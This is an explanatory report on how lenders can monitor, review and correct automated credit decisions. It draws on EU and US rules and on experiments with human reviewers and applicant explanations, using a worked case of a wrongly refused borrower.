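*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) suggests that every system open to challenge should come with a "compliance contract", a set of legal and company rules precise enough for software to check. When someone challenges a decision, a monitoring program would check whether the system followed those rules in that case.

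Lawyers and developers first collect the relevant rules and turn vague terms into measurable ones. In the paper's example, Lufthansa's pricing software raised fares after a competitor went bankrupt. A rule that prices must be comparable to those of earlier years could become a requirement that they stay within 30 percent of the five-year average for the same route and day. Programmers then write the rule in a formal language, and the company discusses it with users and, ideally, the regulator.

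To apply the contract later, the company must have recorded the system's inputs and the "state of the world" at the time of the decision. If the system learns from new data, the check has to use the version that made the decision. Aler Tubella and colleagues would check only challenged decisions, because checking every decision could be slow and expensive, but the company still has to keep records of all its decisions.

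This method would suit an applicant who scored 604 and was refused because of a software fault. It would also catch a debt that a creditor reported after one reminder when the rules require two. It would not catch the error in Ms Brandt's case, because the bank followed its rules and the mistake was in the bureau's data. Aler Tubella and colleagues expected the approach to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world, but credit decisions can depend on outside facts such as whether someone repaid a debt.

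### How far different decisions can be undone

A good record shows what went wrong, but the lender's options also depend on what has happened since.

| Decision | Corrective action | When only compensation remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | New offer on the original terms | The applicant no longer needs the loan |
| Interest rate | Lower the rate and refund the excess | Rarely, since the direct harm is money |
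| Credit limit | Restore the limit and refund fees | A payment has failed and the purchase is lost |
| Frozen account | Release the money and refund charges | A landlord or insurer has ended a contract over a missed payment |
| Payment | Recall or refund it | The recipient has spent the money and can't return it |
| Report to a bureau | Correct or delete it and tell recipients | Another lender has acted on it and the opportunity has passed |
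| Repossession | Return the property and cancel the costs | The lender has sold it to someone else |

These moments are often less sudden than the table suggests. Suppose Ms Brandt borrowed the €8,000 elsewhere for four years at 11 percent, and her own bank would have charged 7 percent. She would pay about €730 more in interest over the full term, but only about €79 of that in the first three months. If her bank then offers her the loan at 7 percent and she can repay the other one without a fee, she avoids most of the loss. To put her where she would have been, the bank would also have to pay her the €79.

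An interest rate is the easiest decision to correct, as long as the lender acts before the higher payments cause other damage. If a borrower misses a payment because the rate was too high, the lender also has to remove the late fee and any report of the default. A refund alone would leave the default in the credit file, where the next lender would see it.

Compensation works much better for some losses than for others. For example, it can make up for extra interest almost completely, but it is a poor substitute for a home that now belongs to another family.

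### Waiting before an irreversible step

A lender can create time for a challenge by waiting before it does something it can't undo. Let c be the cost of waiting in each case, p the share of cases in which waiting prevents a mistake, and h the harm from one mistake. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × h > c

Suppose a lender has repossessed a car and waits two weeks before selling it. Storage costs €140 and the car loses €65 in value, so the cost of waiting, c, is €205. If a wrongful sale would cost the borrower €6,000, waiting is worthwhile when the probability p that it prevents a mistake is more than 3.4 percent, or about one in 29. The lender also has to tell the borrower how to object, because otherwise p will be close to zero.

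Waiting before a sale mostly costs the lender money and mostly benefits the borrower, so a lender that doesn't have to compensate people for wrongful sales will tend to sell too soon. If the lender adds the storage fees to the debt, borrowers who really were in default pay for a protection that didn't help them.

Waiting does especially little harm before a creditor reports a debt to a credit bureau. Other lenders learn of a genuine default two weeks later, but a customer who receives a warning has time to show that the debt isn't theirs. Creditors must already send reminders before reporting an undisputed debt, but these help only if they reach the right person.

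Waiting does not help a refused applicant, and advance warning can defeat the purpose of a freeze. If a bank suspects that a thief has access to an account, a two-week warning would give the thief time to empty it. The bank should freeze the account first, have someone review the case within hours, and allow essential payments such as rent where it safely can.

### What it costs

Storing the records is probably the smallest expense. If a bank decides a million applications a year and each record takes 50 kilobytes, five years of records will take up 250 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Keeping the old models usable takes more work. A bank that updates its model every quarter has 20 versions after five years, each of which may depend on outdated software. The bank should regularly replay some old decisions from each version to check that it can still reproduce them.

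Privacy is a harder problem because the bank would hold detailed financial data about people it turned away, including debts that the credit bureau has since deleted. The bank can keep the records in a separate archive, open them only for reviews and audits, and delete them once the time for legal claims has passed. If it deletes them earlier, a refused applicant may lose the evidence for a valid claim.

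Removing sensitive details helps, but the record should show which information the bank removed and which it never had. A bank could also give applicants the full record and keep only a hash, a short code for checking whether anyone has altered the record. But applicants can lose the record, and nobody can reconstruct the decision from the hash.

Staff are likely to cost the most. Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 people a year and 2 percent of them challenge the decision. If 1,500 cases involve wrong data and take half an hour each, and 500 need a judgement and take three hours each, the bank needs 2,250 hours a year, or between one and two full-time employees. Poor records would raise the figure quickly, because reviewers would have to search for the data before considering each case.

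Record-keeping can also change how staff behave. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which most of those who noticed a change called it positive, but some reported that colleagues had adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. A bank can make such changes harder by having the software store the inputs, scores and times automatically, so that reviewers add only their own reasoning.

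## Monitoring before, during and after the decision

Ms Brandt's bank learned of the wrong entry in her credit file only because she complained. To find similar mistakes about people who don't complain, a lender has to monitor its system from before the first decision until well after it has sent the refusals. The table gives examples of what it could monitor. The trigger values are invented, and each lender would have to set its own.

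| Stage | What to watch | Who watches | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Errors in bureau data | Data team, with the bureau | More than 1 percent of checked debts are wrong |
| Before use | Refusals of people who repaid, by group | Independent model testers | One group's rate is 1.25 times another's |
| During use | Scores and refusal rate | Model developers | The refusal rate moves by 3 points in a month |
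| During use | Overrides | Head of lending | Staff override the same rule in 10 percent of cases |
| During use | Applications the model can't handle | Risk analysts | Any such application, before a refusal |
| After the decision | Causes of reversals | Complaints team | Two reversals with the same cause |
| After the decision | Time taken by reviews | Compliance officer | A case is still open after 21 days |
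| After the decision | Refusals nobody challenged | Internal audit | The estimated error rate exceeds 2 percent |

### Before the first decision

A bank can test bureau data by comparing it with an outside source. For example, it could ask creditors about 500 debts that the bureau lists as unpaid. If 15 turn out to be repaid, 3 percent of the sampled entries are wrong, and the bank should stop refusing people because of such entries until the bureau has found the cause. This check could have kept Ms Brandt from being refused.

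The bank should also check whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Suppose its old loan data contain 2,000 men and 2,000 women who all repaid, and the new cut-off would have refused 160 of the men (8 percent) and 260 of the women (13 percent). Everyone in the comparison repaid, so the bank can't justify the gap by saying these women were worse payers.

Comparing ethnic groups is harder because EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, lets firms use sensitive data to find and correct certain kinds of bias if other data would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission does not require firms that merely use a high-risk system to look for bias.

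### While the system is in use

A model drifts when it becomes less accurate because its applicants change, or because the link between their data and repayment changes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that a model can deteriorate without any obvious failure, while processor and memory use look normal.

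Lenders often measure changes in their applicants with the population stability index:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants in score band i when the bank built the model, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 20 percent of applicants used to score below 600, 50 percent between 600 and 700, and 30 percent above 700. The shares are now 30, 45 and 25 percent. The index is about 0.055, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.1 counts as stable. But with a cut-off of 600, the bank now refuses 30 percent of applicants, up from 20 percent. It should watch the refusal rate as well as the index, and find out whether a recession, a new advertising campaign or a fault in the data caused the change.

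Overrides also need careful monitoring. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published a self-assessment list for the EU institutions it supervises, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It includes recording and analysing every override, and measuring how often staff override the system and how many errors they detect. The number of overrides means little without the number of errors detected. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and staff override 50. If they pick the right 50, they correct every mistake. If they pick at random, they will on average correct two or three mistakes and overturn 47 or 48 correct recommendations.

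A lender can measure how well staff catch mistakes by slipping invented cases with known errors into their work. Airports test security screeners in the same way, using software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage. If staff catch 26 of 40 planted errors, they probably miss about a third of errors of that kind. Real mistakes may be harder to spot, so staff probably miss a larger share of them.

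Some applications should go to a person before the software refuses them. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that a system may not hand over difficult cases, even when it detects high uncertainty, unless its designers build in a way to do so. A simple rule could help applicants like the man with the severance pay. The bank could have an analyst review every applicant who has no income but has enough savings to cover a year of living costs and loan payments. This only works if the bank asks about savings and someone has thought of such cases in advance.

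Staff who suspect a fault that affects many people also need a way to act. The EDPS checklist says they should be able to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. For a lender, halting could mean holding back refusals while approvals continue, since a few days' delay harms most applicants less than a wrong refusal.

### After the decision

The lender should record why each reversal happened. "Customer provided new information" is too broad a category because it covers both a pay rise and a credit bureau error that may have affected thousands of people. If the complaints team records which entry was wrong and where it came from, it can notice when the same source causes a second reversal.

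Monitoring should also track more than the average review time. If 90 reviews take ten days and ten take 80 days, the average is only 17 days, but the ten people who waited longest may have borrowed elsewhere before their reviews ended. The time measured should include the wait until the customer gets the loan or the refund.

### Why challenges miss most errors

Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications in a year and 4,000 of the refusals are wrong, meaning the data was false or the lender misapplied its own rules. Applicants challenge 1,000 refusals, and reviewers correctly reverse 300 and uphold the other 700.

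The reversal rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30 percent. But the lender has corrected only 300 of its 4,000 errors, or 7.5 percent. The other 3,700 people have not complained, and the lender cannot tell from its complaints data how many of them there are.

The reversal rate can even fall when a lender corrects more errors. Suppose the lender writes clearer refusal letters, and the next year 3,000 people challenge their refusals and reviewers rightly reverse 600. The reversal rate falls to 20 percent, although the lender has corrected twice as many errors as the year before. A manager who watched only that rate might conclude that the system had improved and the letters were encouraging pointless complaints.

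To estimate the errors that remain, the lender can draw a random sample of 1,000 from the 99,000 refusals that nobody challenged. The true error rate among them is

p = 3,700 / 99,000 ≈ 3.7 percent

so the sample should contain about 37 wrong refusals. Chance will make the number somewhat higher or lower. The usual formula for a 95 percent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 1,000)

which gives roughly 2.6 to 4.9 percent. The lender can conclude that between about 2,500 and 4,900 wrong refusals still stand. That is too imprecise to show a small improvement from one year to the next, but it is easily precise enough to show that the complaints process misses most errors.

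The estimate depends on how well the lender checks each case. Since the file alone would not reveal an error like Ms Brandt's, the lender has to ask the sampled applicants whether their data is correct and ask creditors about disputed debts. If the lender checks only the files and finds a third of the errors, the estimate drops to about 1.2 percent. Applicants who don't reply can also skew the estimate, since they may have more errors in their files than those who do.

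The precision of the estimate depends much more on the number of files sampled than on the percentage. The EDPS checklist gives 10 percent as an example sampling rate. For this lender, that would be almost 10,000 files, far more than it needs for a rough estimate. For a small lender with 2,000 refusals, it would be only 200 files, and an estimate of 3.7 percent would be uncertain by about 2.6 percentage points either way.

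A lender may reasonably check a larger share of files where it expects more errors, but it then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose it checks 500 of 9,000 refusals close to the cut-off and finds 50 errors, and checks 500 of the other 90,000 refusals and finds 15. Combining the samples gives 65 errors in 1,000 files, or 6.5 percent, which is too high because refusals close to the cut-off are half of the files checked but only about 9 percent of all refusals. The correct estimate is 10 percent of 9,000 plus 3 percent of 90,000, which is 3,600 errors in 99,000 refusals, or 3.6 percent.

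### The repayments nobody sees

A bank cannot learn from any sample how many refused applicants would have repaid, because it never lent to them. If it approves a loan, it can wait two years and see whether the borrower pays.

The bank therefore learns about only one of its two kinds of mistake. If it approves 7,000 people and 350 default, it knows it was too optimistic about those 350. If it refuses 3,000 others, it can't tell whether 300 or 2,500 of them would have paid. Suppose the model wrongly treats people who have recently moved to the country as bad risks. The bank refuses most of them, collects almost no data on how they repay, and may train its next model on loans to everyone else. The mistake can persist for years without appearing in any default statistics.

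This also weakens the test for group differences done before the model is used. The 2,000 women in the old loan data had all passed an earlier cut-off, so the data include nobody the previous model wrongly refused.

Lenders can partly estimate how refused applicants would have repaid by checking bureau data for those who borrowed elsewhere. But those people may not be typical, because another lender accepted them, and they may have paid a higher rate, which makes default more likely. A lender can also approve a random selection of applicants just below its cut-off and track their repayments. This gives the best evidence available, but the lender bears the losses and some borrowers end up with debts they can't pay. In the EU, a lender could do this only if it had set its cut-off higher than the consumer credit directive requires, for instance to earn more per loan.

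For most refusals, a lender can find out whether it used the right data and followed its own policy, but not whether the policy led to the right decision about the person.

### Supervising the system or the case

Since challenges reach so few errors, some people argue that staff should supervise the system as a whole and spend less time on single cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate three kinds of oversight:

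- In real-time oversight, someone watches individual outputs and stops or changes them before they do harm. At a bank, this could be the analyst who handles a yellow light.
- In systemic oversight, developers study results across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. They might look for drift, or for differences between groups over several weeks.
- In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts, for example a compliance officer who uses complaints to order a new version of the model.

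The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. It proposes a way to organise oversight and offers no evidence that one kind works better than another. Ms Brandt's review has no obvious place in it, because real-time oversight ends before her refusal takes effect and systemic oversight is meant to prevent future harm. Gaube and colleagues say that a system needs at least these three layers, so a fourth could be added to repair past decisions.

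The main argument for supervising systems is that it can prevent more errors than reviewing individual decisions corrects. Suppose 1,200 of the 4,000 wrong refusals come from one fault in the bureau's data. Repairing it would prevent about 1,200 wrong refusals the following year, four times as many as the reviewers corrected. The EDPS (2025) argues that relying on human operators as a last safeguard risks making defective systems seem legitimate. It wants institutional checks as well, such as public evaluation and approval before anyone uses a system.

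One objection is that none of this helps a person who has already been refused. If Ms Brandt's bank improves its model next spring, she still won't have her €8,000. The EDPS makes this point about sampling in the same paper. Sampling finds mistakes only after the decisions have taken effect, and people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices and that can't be corrected immediately.

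System-wide supervision is also bad at finding rare cases. If five people a year apply while living on severance pay and are refused, the refusals will not noticeably change any average, and the software will have applied its rules correctly to all five. The bank will probably learn of the problem only if one of them objects and someone listens.

The argument for supervising systems is persuasive about preventing errors, but supervision does little for people who have already suffered one. The argument is much stronger if the lender also reopens the decisions that a fault affected.

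### The look-back

In a look-back, a firm re-examines all past decisions that one fault may have affected. It usually starts after the firm reverses a single decision for a reason that could apply to other people.

Ms Brandt's reviewer first has to find out why the bureau listed her debt as unpaid. A clerk may have mistyped one account number, in which case nobody else is affected. To test this, the bureau could check 60 other repaid debts from the same creditor. If a fault affected 5 percent of that creditor's repaid debts, the chance of finding no error in 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 percent. Finding no errors would therefore make a widespread fault unlikely, but the check could easily miss a fault that affected one account in 500.

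Suppose the bureau does find more errors. From 3 March to 20 June, its software failed to read repayment notices from one debt collector, and 5,200 repaid debts stayed on file as unpaid. Ms Brandt's bank had bought reports on 240 of these people. It now uses its decision records to rerun all 240 decisions with the debt marked as repaid:

| Original decision | Number | Result with correct data |
|---|---|---|
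| Refused | 90 | 55 qualify, 35 remain below the cut-off |
| Approved | 150 | 70 qualify for a lower rate, 80 see no change |

The bank has to change 125 decisions. Only four of the 55 people it wrongly refused had complained, so without the look-back the other 51 would have got nothing. The 70 borrowers who paid too much had even less reason to complain, since they got their loans.

A bank looking for decisions affected by the bureau's error should search from March until the date the last entry was corrected. The bureau repaired its software on 20 June, but if it didn't correct the old entries until September, lenders went on using them all summer. A search that stopped in June would miss some of the people affected.

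The bank should then contact people without waiting for them to object. It can offer the 55 a loan on the original terms, after checking that they can still afford it, and refund the extra interest to the other 70. If a fault had raised scores instead, the bank would have to honour most of its mistaken approvals under the consumer credit directive.

Look-backs need cooperation between people who often work separately. The complaints team knows about the reversal, the developers can search the records, and the bureau knows who else received the data. In their review, Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools often detect or document problems in one part of a system but rarely connect the warning, the records and the person responsible. Selecting the studies took a lot of judgement, and the two reviewers often disagreed about borderline papers, but the gap they describe would stop a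 look-back. The EDPS checklist has a similar gap. It includes a root-cause analysis after a failure, and lessons for training and system updates, but no step for reopening earlier decisions.

### What European law requires

Three articles of the AI Act deal with monitoring of high-risk systems, which include most AI systems for assessing creditworthiness.

Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the firm that develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stop it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. The article does not give applicants a right to have an overseer use these abilities.

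Article 26 requires a lender that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also monitor how the system works and make sure the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law, so that duty may change little for them.

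Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. A bank that builds its own model has to comply with all three articles.

The EU has postponed most of this. Under the amendment of July 2026, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to creditworthiness systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the date is fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so lenders shouldn't count on another delay. Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance* reports that the duties stay the same, but that draft guidelines from the European Commission would leave out tools used only for pricing, which could exclude software that sets interest rates.

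The date for Article 72 is less clear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers only Chapter III. Article 72 is in a later chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are in the postponed chapter. The right to an explanation in Article 86 has the same problem. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. The sensible reading is that lenders don't have to comply with Article 72 before December 2027 either.

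Many existing systems may remain exempt for longer, because a system already in use before the new date falls under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives banks a reason to avoid thoroughly redesigning a model from 2026 when monitoring shows that it has become inaccurate, since the redesign could bring it under the Act. Banks lose money on inaccurate models, so most will probably update them anyway, but they may prefer small adjustments to a full redesign.

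Until then, European banks have the European Banking Authority's guidelines on loan origination, which have applied to new loans since 30 June 2021. Banks and their supervisors must make every effort to comply with them. A bank that uses automated models should have procedures to prevent bias, ensure good input data, and trace inputs and outputs. It should also regularly assess the quality of the output, including by comparing predictions with what happened. The bank can do this for approved loans but, for the reasons above, learns almost nothing from it about the people it refused.

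### The American guidance

On 17 April 2026, US banking supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, recommends testing models before use, monitoring them afterwards and comparing their output with real outcomes. It also recommends that banks apply the same principles to models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code or data secret.

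The supervisors expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, so it wouldn't apply to a language model that decided on loans, although the bank would still need suitable controls. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It covers credit scores, which are statistical estimates, but may not cover a rule that adds 2 percent of a debt to someone's monthly payments.

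The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking.

It also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from using models, such as financial losses, reporting errors and poor management decisions. It does not mention overrides or refused applicants. The "effective challenge" it recommends is criticism by independent experts, not complaints from customers. A bank could follow all this advice without sampling its refusals, because a wrongly refused customer costs the bank only the profit on a loan it never made.

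## Controlled experiments on explanations and human reviewers

Ms Brandt's refusal will change only if she notices the error and a reviewer then corrects it. Experiments have tested versions of both steps, mostly under much easier conditions than applicants and bank staff face. Participants playing applicants were very good at spotting wrong data but much worse at spotting a bad rule. Participants who made the final decision after seeing software's advice often departed from it, but this did not reliably improve the results.

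### Whether applicants notice an error

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, ran an online experiment on the first step, challenging a decision. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five decisions on credit card applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant, treated the profile on the screen as correct, and accepted or challenged each decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for right answers.

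The researchers used real credit files to build a simple model that predicted whether someone would miss a payment within a year. Two of the five decisions, an approval and a refusal, were correct. The other three were wrong refusals, each with a different cause:

- The lender's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- The model relied only on debt collection accounts and ignored the applicant's income of £180,000 and low use of existing credit.
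- The model failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation at random. The table shows the share of participants who judged correctly (to within about a percentage point) and the share who felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision.

| Explanation | Wrong data | Reliance on one fact | Relevant facts ignored | All five decisions | Felt confident |
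|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data, with sources and averages | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% | 72% |
| Only the factors used, with their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% | 78% |
| Factors used, with importance, sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 78% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 75% | 76% |

The first error closely resembles Ms Brandt's, and more than nine in ten participants caught it whichever explanation they saw. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the best explanation gained only two or three percentage points, less than the five the researchers had set as the smallest difference that would matter.

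Participants had the correct data next to the lender's data and were asked to compare the two. Ms Brandt has to obtain the lender's data herself and may have to search for a bank statement from years ago. Still, the result supports Huang and Grote's proposal to show applicants their data, which a lender could do in the refusal letter.

Even if applicants were this good at spotting errors, most challenges could still be unfounded, because about 6 percent of participants challenged the correct refusal. Suppose the lender from the monitoring example issues 100,000 refusals, of which 4,000 are wrong, all because of errors in the data. If applicants behaved as in the experiment, 3,680 of those wrongly refused would object, along with 5,760 whose refusals were correct. About 39 percent of the challenges would be justified, and a reviewer who sees mostly weak cases may start to expect them.

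The real share could be even lower, because the correct refusal in the experiment was an easy case. That applicant had four recent debt collection accounts and was using 96 percent of the available credit.

### How knowing the rule can discourage a challenge

Participants who also saw the exact decision rule were worse at spotting bad reasoning. The share who challenged the reliance on one fact fell from 71 to 59 percent, and the share who challenged the failure to consider relevant facts fell from 36 to 31 percent. The two groups saw the same explanation apart from the rule, so the rule almost certainly caused the difference.

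Belton and colleagues suggest that once people know the rule, they check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not design the experiment to find out why explanations work.

The full list of data may have done best simply because it compared the applicant's income with the average for past applicants, about £43,000, which made an income of £280,000 stand out. The other explanations listed only what the model had used. This difference could explain much of the gap between the first row of the table and the others, but not the extra drop when the researchers added the rule.

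This result is a concern for the man with the severance pay, because his bank also ignored something relevant. A clear statement that the bank refuses people without a regular income might persuade him that he has no case. EU law may encourage such statements, because the CJEU requires firms to explain the procedure and principles they "actually applied". A lender could reduce the problem by listing the data it did not use and asking whether any of it should have counted.

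The participants who accepted these refusals may not have been mistaken. The researchers called a refusal wrong if it conflicted with their own prediction of missed payments. A cautious lender might still refuse someone with a high income and a recent debt collection account, and participants who knew the rule may have been judging only whether the lender had followed its policy.

The messages also told participants that the tool did not make decisions on its own and that credit card officers were involved. People might react differently if they knew that software alone had refused them.

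### Confidence, fairness and correction

The explanations that made people worse at judging decisions also made them more confident. Only 62 percent of those who saw the full list of data thought they had enough information, compared with 74 to 78 percent in the other groups. A lender that chose its refusal letter based on which version customers preferred could easily choose one that makes its mistakes harder to spot.

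Perceived fairness is an equally unreliable guide to whether decisions get corrected. Belton and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on perceived fairness. Binns and colleagues found that the style of explanation mattered less to people's sense of justice than the situation in which a firm used the algorithm. Dodge and colleagues, with 160 participants, found that the type of explanation did affect how fair a decision seemed. Neither result is about how many wrong decisions people corrected.

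The same distinction applies to appeals. Suppose a bank adds a button for human review to its refusal letters, and its reviewers confirm every refusal. Customers might well find the process fairer because someone listened to them, but the bank would make no additional loans. An experiment on appeals therefore needs to measure reversals of wrong decisions separately from customers' opinions. Feeling fairly treated has some value of its own, though it could also persuade people with a good case to give up.

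### Professionals with the last word

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct biased software. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany. About half worked in banking and chose whom to lend to, and the rest worked in human resources and chose whom to hire.

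The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already played a simple lending game. Each received 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and could repay the lender any amount from 0 to 300. The researchers trained two kinds of model on the results: "generic" models, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and "fair" models, which left out both characteristics.

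Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. A third got no AI advice, a third got advice from the fair AI and a third got advice from the generic AI. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Bankers earned the amount that one of their chosen borrowers had repaid.

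The advice did not improve the bankers' results. Without AI, they got back an average of 109 units for every 100 they lent, about as much as if they had chosen at random. They got back 110 with the generic AI and 107 with the fair AI. If they had always followed the advice, they would have got back 120 and 115 respectively, though these figures may be too optimistic because the models were trained on data from the same 528 people.

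The professionals often went against the AI's grades. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

The advice still changed who got chosen, since even a weak influence adds up over more than 11,000 choices. Without AI, the professionals as a whole tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference. In their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues write that the generic AI turned the preference into discrimination against women. The 2025 report gives a more cautious account in its detailed results, where the preference for women was weaker overall with the generic AI and reversed among male participants.

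The results on nationality were clearer. The generic AI led participants to choose fewer Italians, and the fair AI did not remove German participants' existing bias against Italians.

The Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but the evidence is weaker for lending than for hiring. Bankers who worked without AI did not discriminate by gender or nationality, and the main results on how the AI changed discrimination combine both professions. The lending game also left out the most common worry about a loan, that the borrower won't have the money to repay it, because every borrower had 300 units and only decided how much to return.

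In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank could give its reviewers this guidance before they handle their first case.

### Making an estimate before seeing the score

An older experiment tested whether the way people receive a score affects how well they use it. In 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 732 members of the public to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 real loans that the online lender Lending Club had made in 2015. They chose a probability from 0 to 100 percent and earned up to five cents per loan, depending on this score:

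score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Someone who predicted a 30 percent chance of default for a borrower who repaid would score 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

Participants worked under one of six conditions. Some had no help, and some saw only the model's prediction. The others started with the prediction already filled in, made their own estimate before seeing it, received an explanation with it, or learned the true outcome after each loan.

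Participants without help scored 0.757 on average. Those who saw the model's prediction scored 0.802, and those who made their own estimate before seeing it scored 0.813. The model alone did better than all three groups, scoring 0.823.

The results give little support to the idea that an independent first look helps people catch the software's mistakes. Participants in that group scored 0.799 with their first estimates, so they already had three-quarters of their advantage over people without help before seeing the model's prediction for the loan in question. Green and Chen think that earlier predictions had taught them how to judge later loans. Across the conditions, people also tended to do better the more often they matched the model.

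Participants were poor at telling when the model was wrong. In the loan experiment, only those who received an explanation relied on the model more when its predictions were better. The same kind of explanation had the opposite effect in a parallel experiment on whether defendants would violate the terms of pretrial release, so it is not a dependable remedy.

Showing participants the true outcomes made their predictions worse. After the first loan, they predicted zero risk far more often, apparently because each outcome was a clear yes or no. Greater confidence did not mean better predictions either, and among participants who made their own estimate first, the more confident ones did slightly worse.

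In a NeurIPS talk on these experiments, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Chen adds that seeing risk scores made participants more averse to risk. If bank reviewers react the same way, a low score will make them less willing to reverse a refusal, even when they have good evidence for doing so.

### Anchoring

Anchoring means that a number someone has already seen pulls their judgement towards it. Green and Chen measure the pull of a model's prediction as

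I = (p − b) / (r − b)

where b is the estimate a person would make without the model, r is the model's prediction and p is the person's final estimate. If I is 0, the person ignored the model. If it is 1, they adopted its prediction.

Suppose a reviewer who hadn't seen the score would give the man with the severance pay a 6 percent chance of default. The software predicts 30 percent, and the bank lends only when the chance is below 10 percent. If the reviewer gives both numbers equal weight, the final estimate is 18 percent and the bank refuses the man again. It would refuse him if the reviewer gave the software's prediction any weight above one-sixth.

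Anchoring is less of a risk for Ms Brandt because her reviewer corrects one entry and reruns the model, which gives 612 regardless of what the reviewer thought of the 574. Anchoring could still affect how sceptically the reviewer reads her bank statement.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology specialists who estimated a quantity from tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They gave the advice about half the weight in their final estimates, whether it improved their first estimate or made it worse. The advice appeared to influence them more under time pressure, which is a reason not to give reviewers tight case quotas.

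These specialists had already formed a view, so making an estimate first doesn't remove anchoring, though it may reduce it. In Green and Chen's experiment on defendants, participants who saw the model's prediction without first making their own estimate gave higher risk estimates, relative to the prediction, for black defendants than for white ones. This racial bias was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points among participants who made their own estimate first. The loan data contained no information on race, so the researchers could not repeat this test for borrowers.

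The order in which people read the evidence also matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on consumer products, AI summaries influenced people more when shown before other customers' reviews than when shown after. The reviews had the same influence in either position. Choosing a product is very different from reviewing a loan, but a bank could easily apply the idea by having reviewers read the applicant's message and documents before they see the score.

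Even if the score is hidden, a reviewer who receives a challenge from Ms Brandt knows that the bank refused her, since she would have no reason to complain otherwise. To avoid this, the bank could remove the result from her file and mix the file with new applications that analysts are already assessing. This would suit cases like the severance pay, where the reviewer has to judge afresh. It would waste time on a wrong debt entry that a replay can settle.

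### Why advice is a poor stand-in for review

In the lending experiments, people received advice before deciding, whereas a reviewer at a bank starts with a refusal that the bank has already sent. Green and Chen came closest to the reviewer's situation when they filled in the model's prediction in advance and let participants change it. Those participants did about as well as people who only saw the prediction. Unlike a reviewer who reverses a refusal, however, they did not have to tell a customer that their employer had been wrong.

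The experiments also left out the main advantage of a real review, which is that the applicant can supply new facts, such as a bank statement or an explanation of an unusual income. Green and Chen's participants saw the same seven facts about each loan that the model used, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals had no information about an applicant that the generic AI lacked. The poor results are therefore good evidence that people add little when they judge the same data the software used, but weak evidence about a reviewer who receives new facts.

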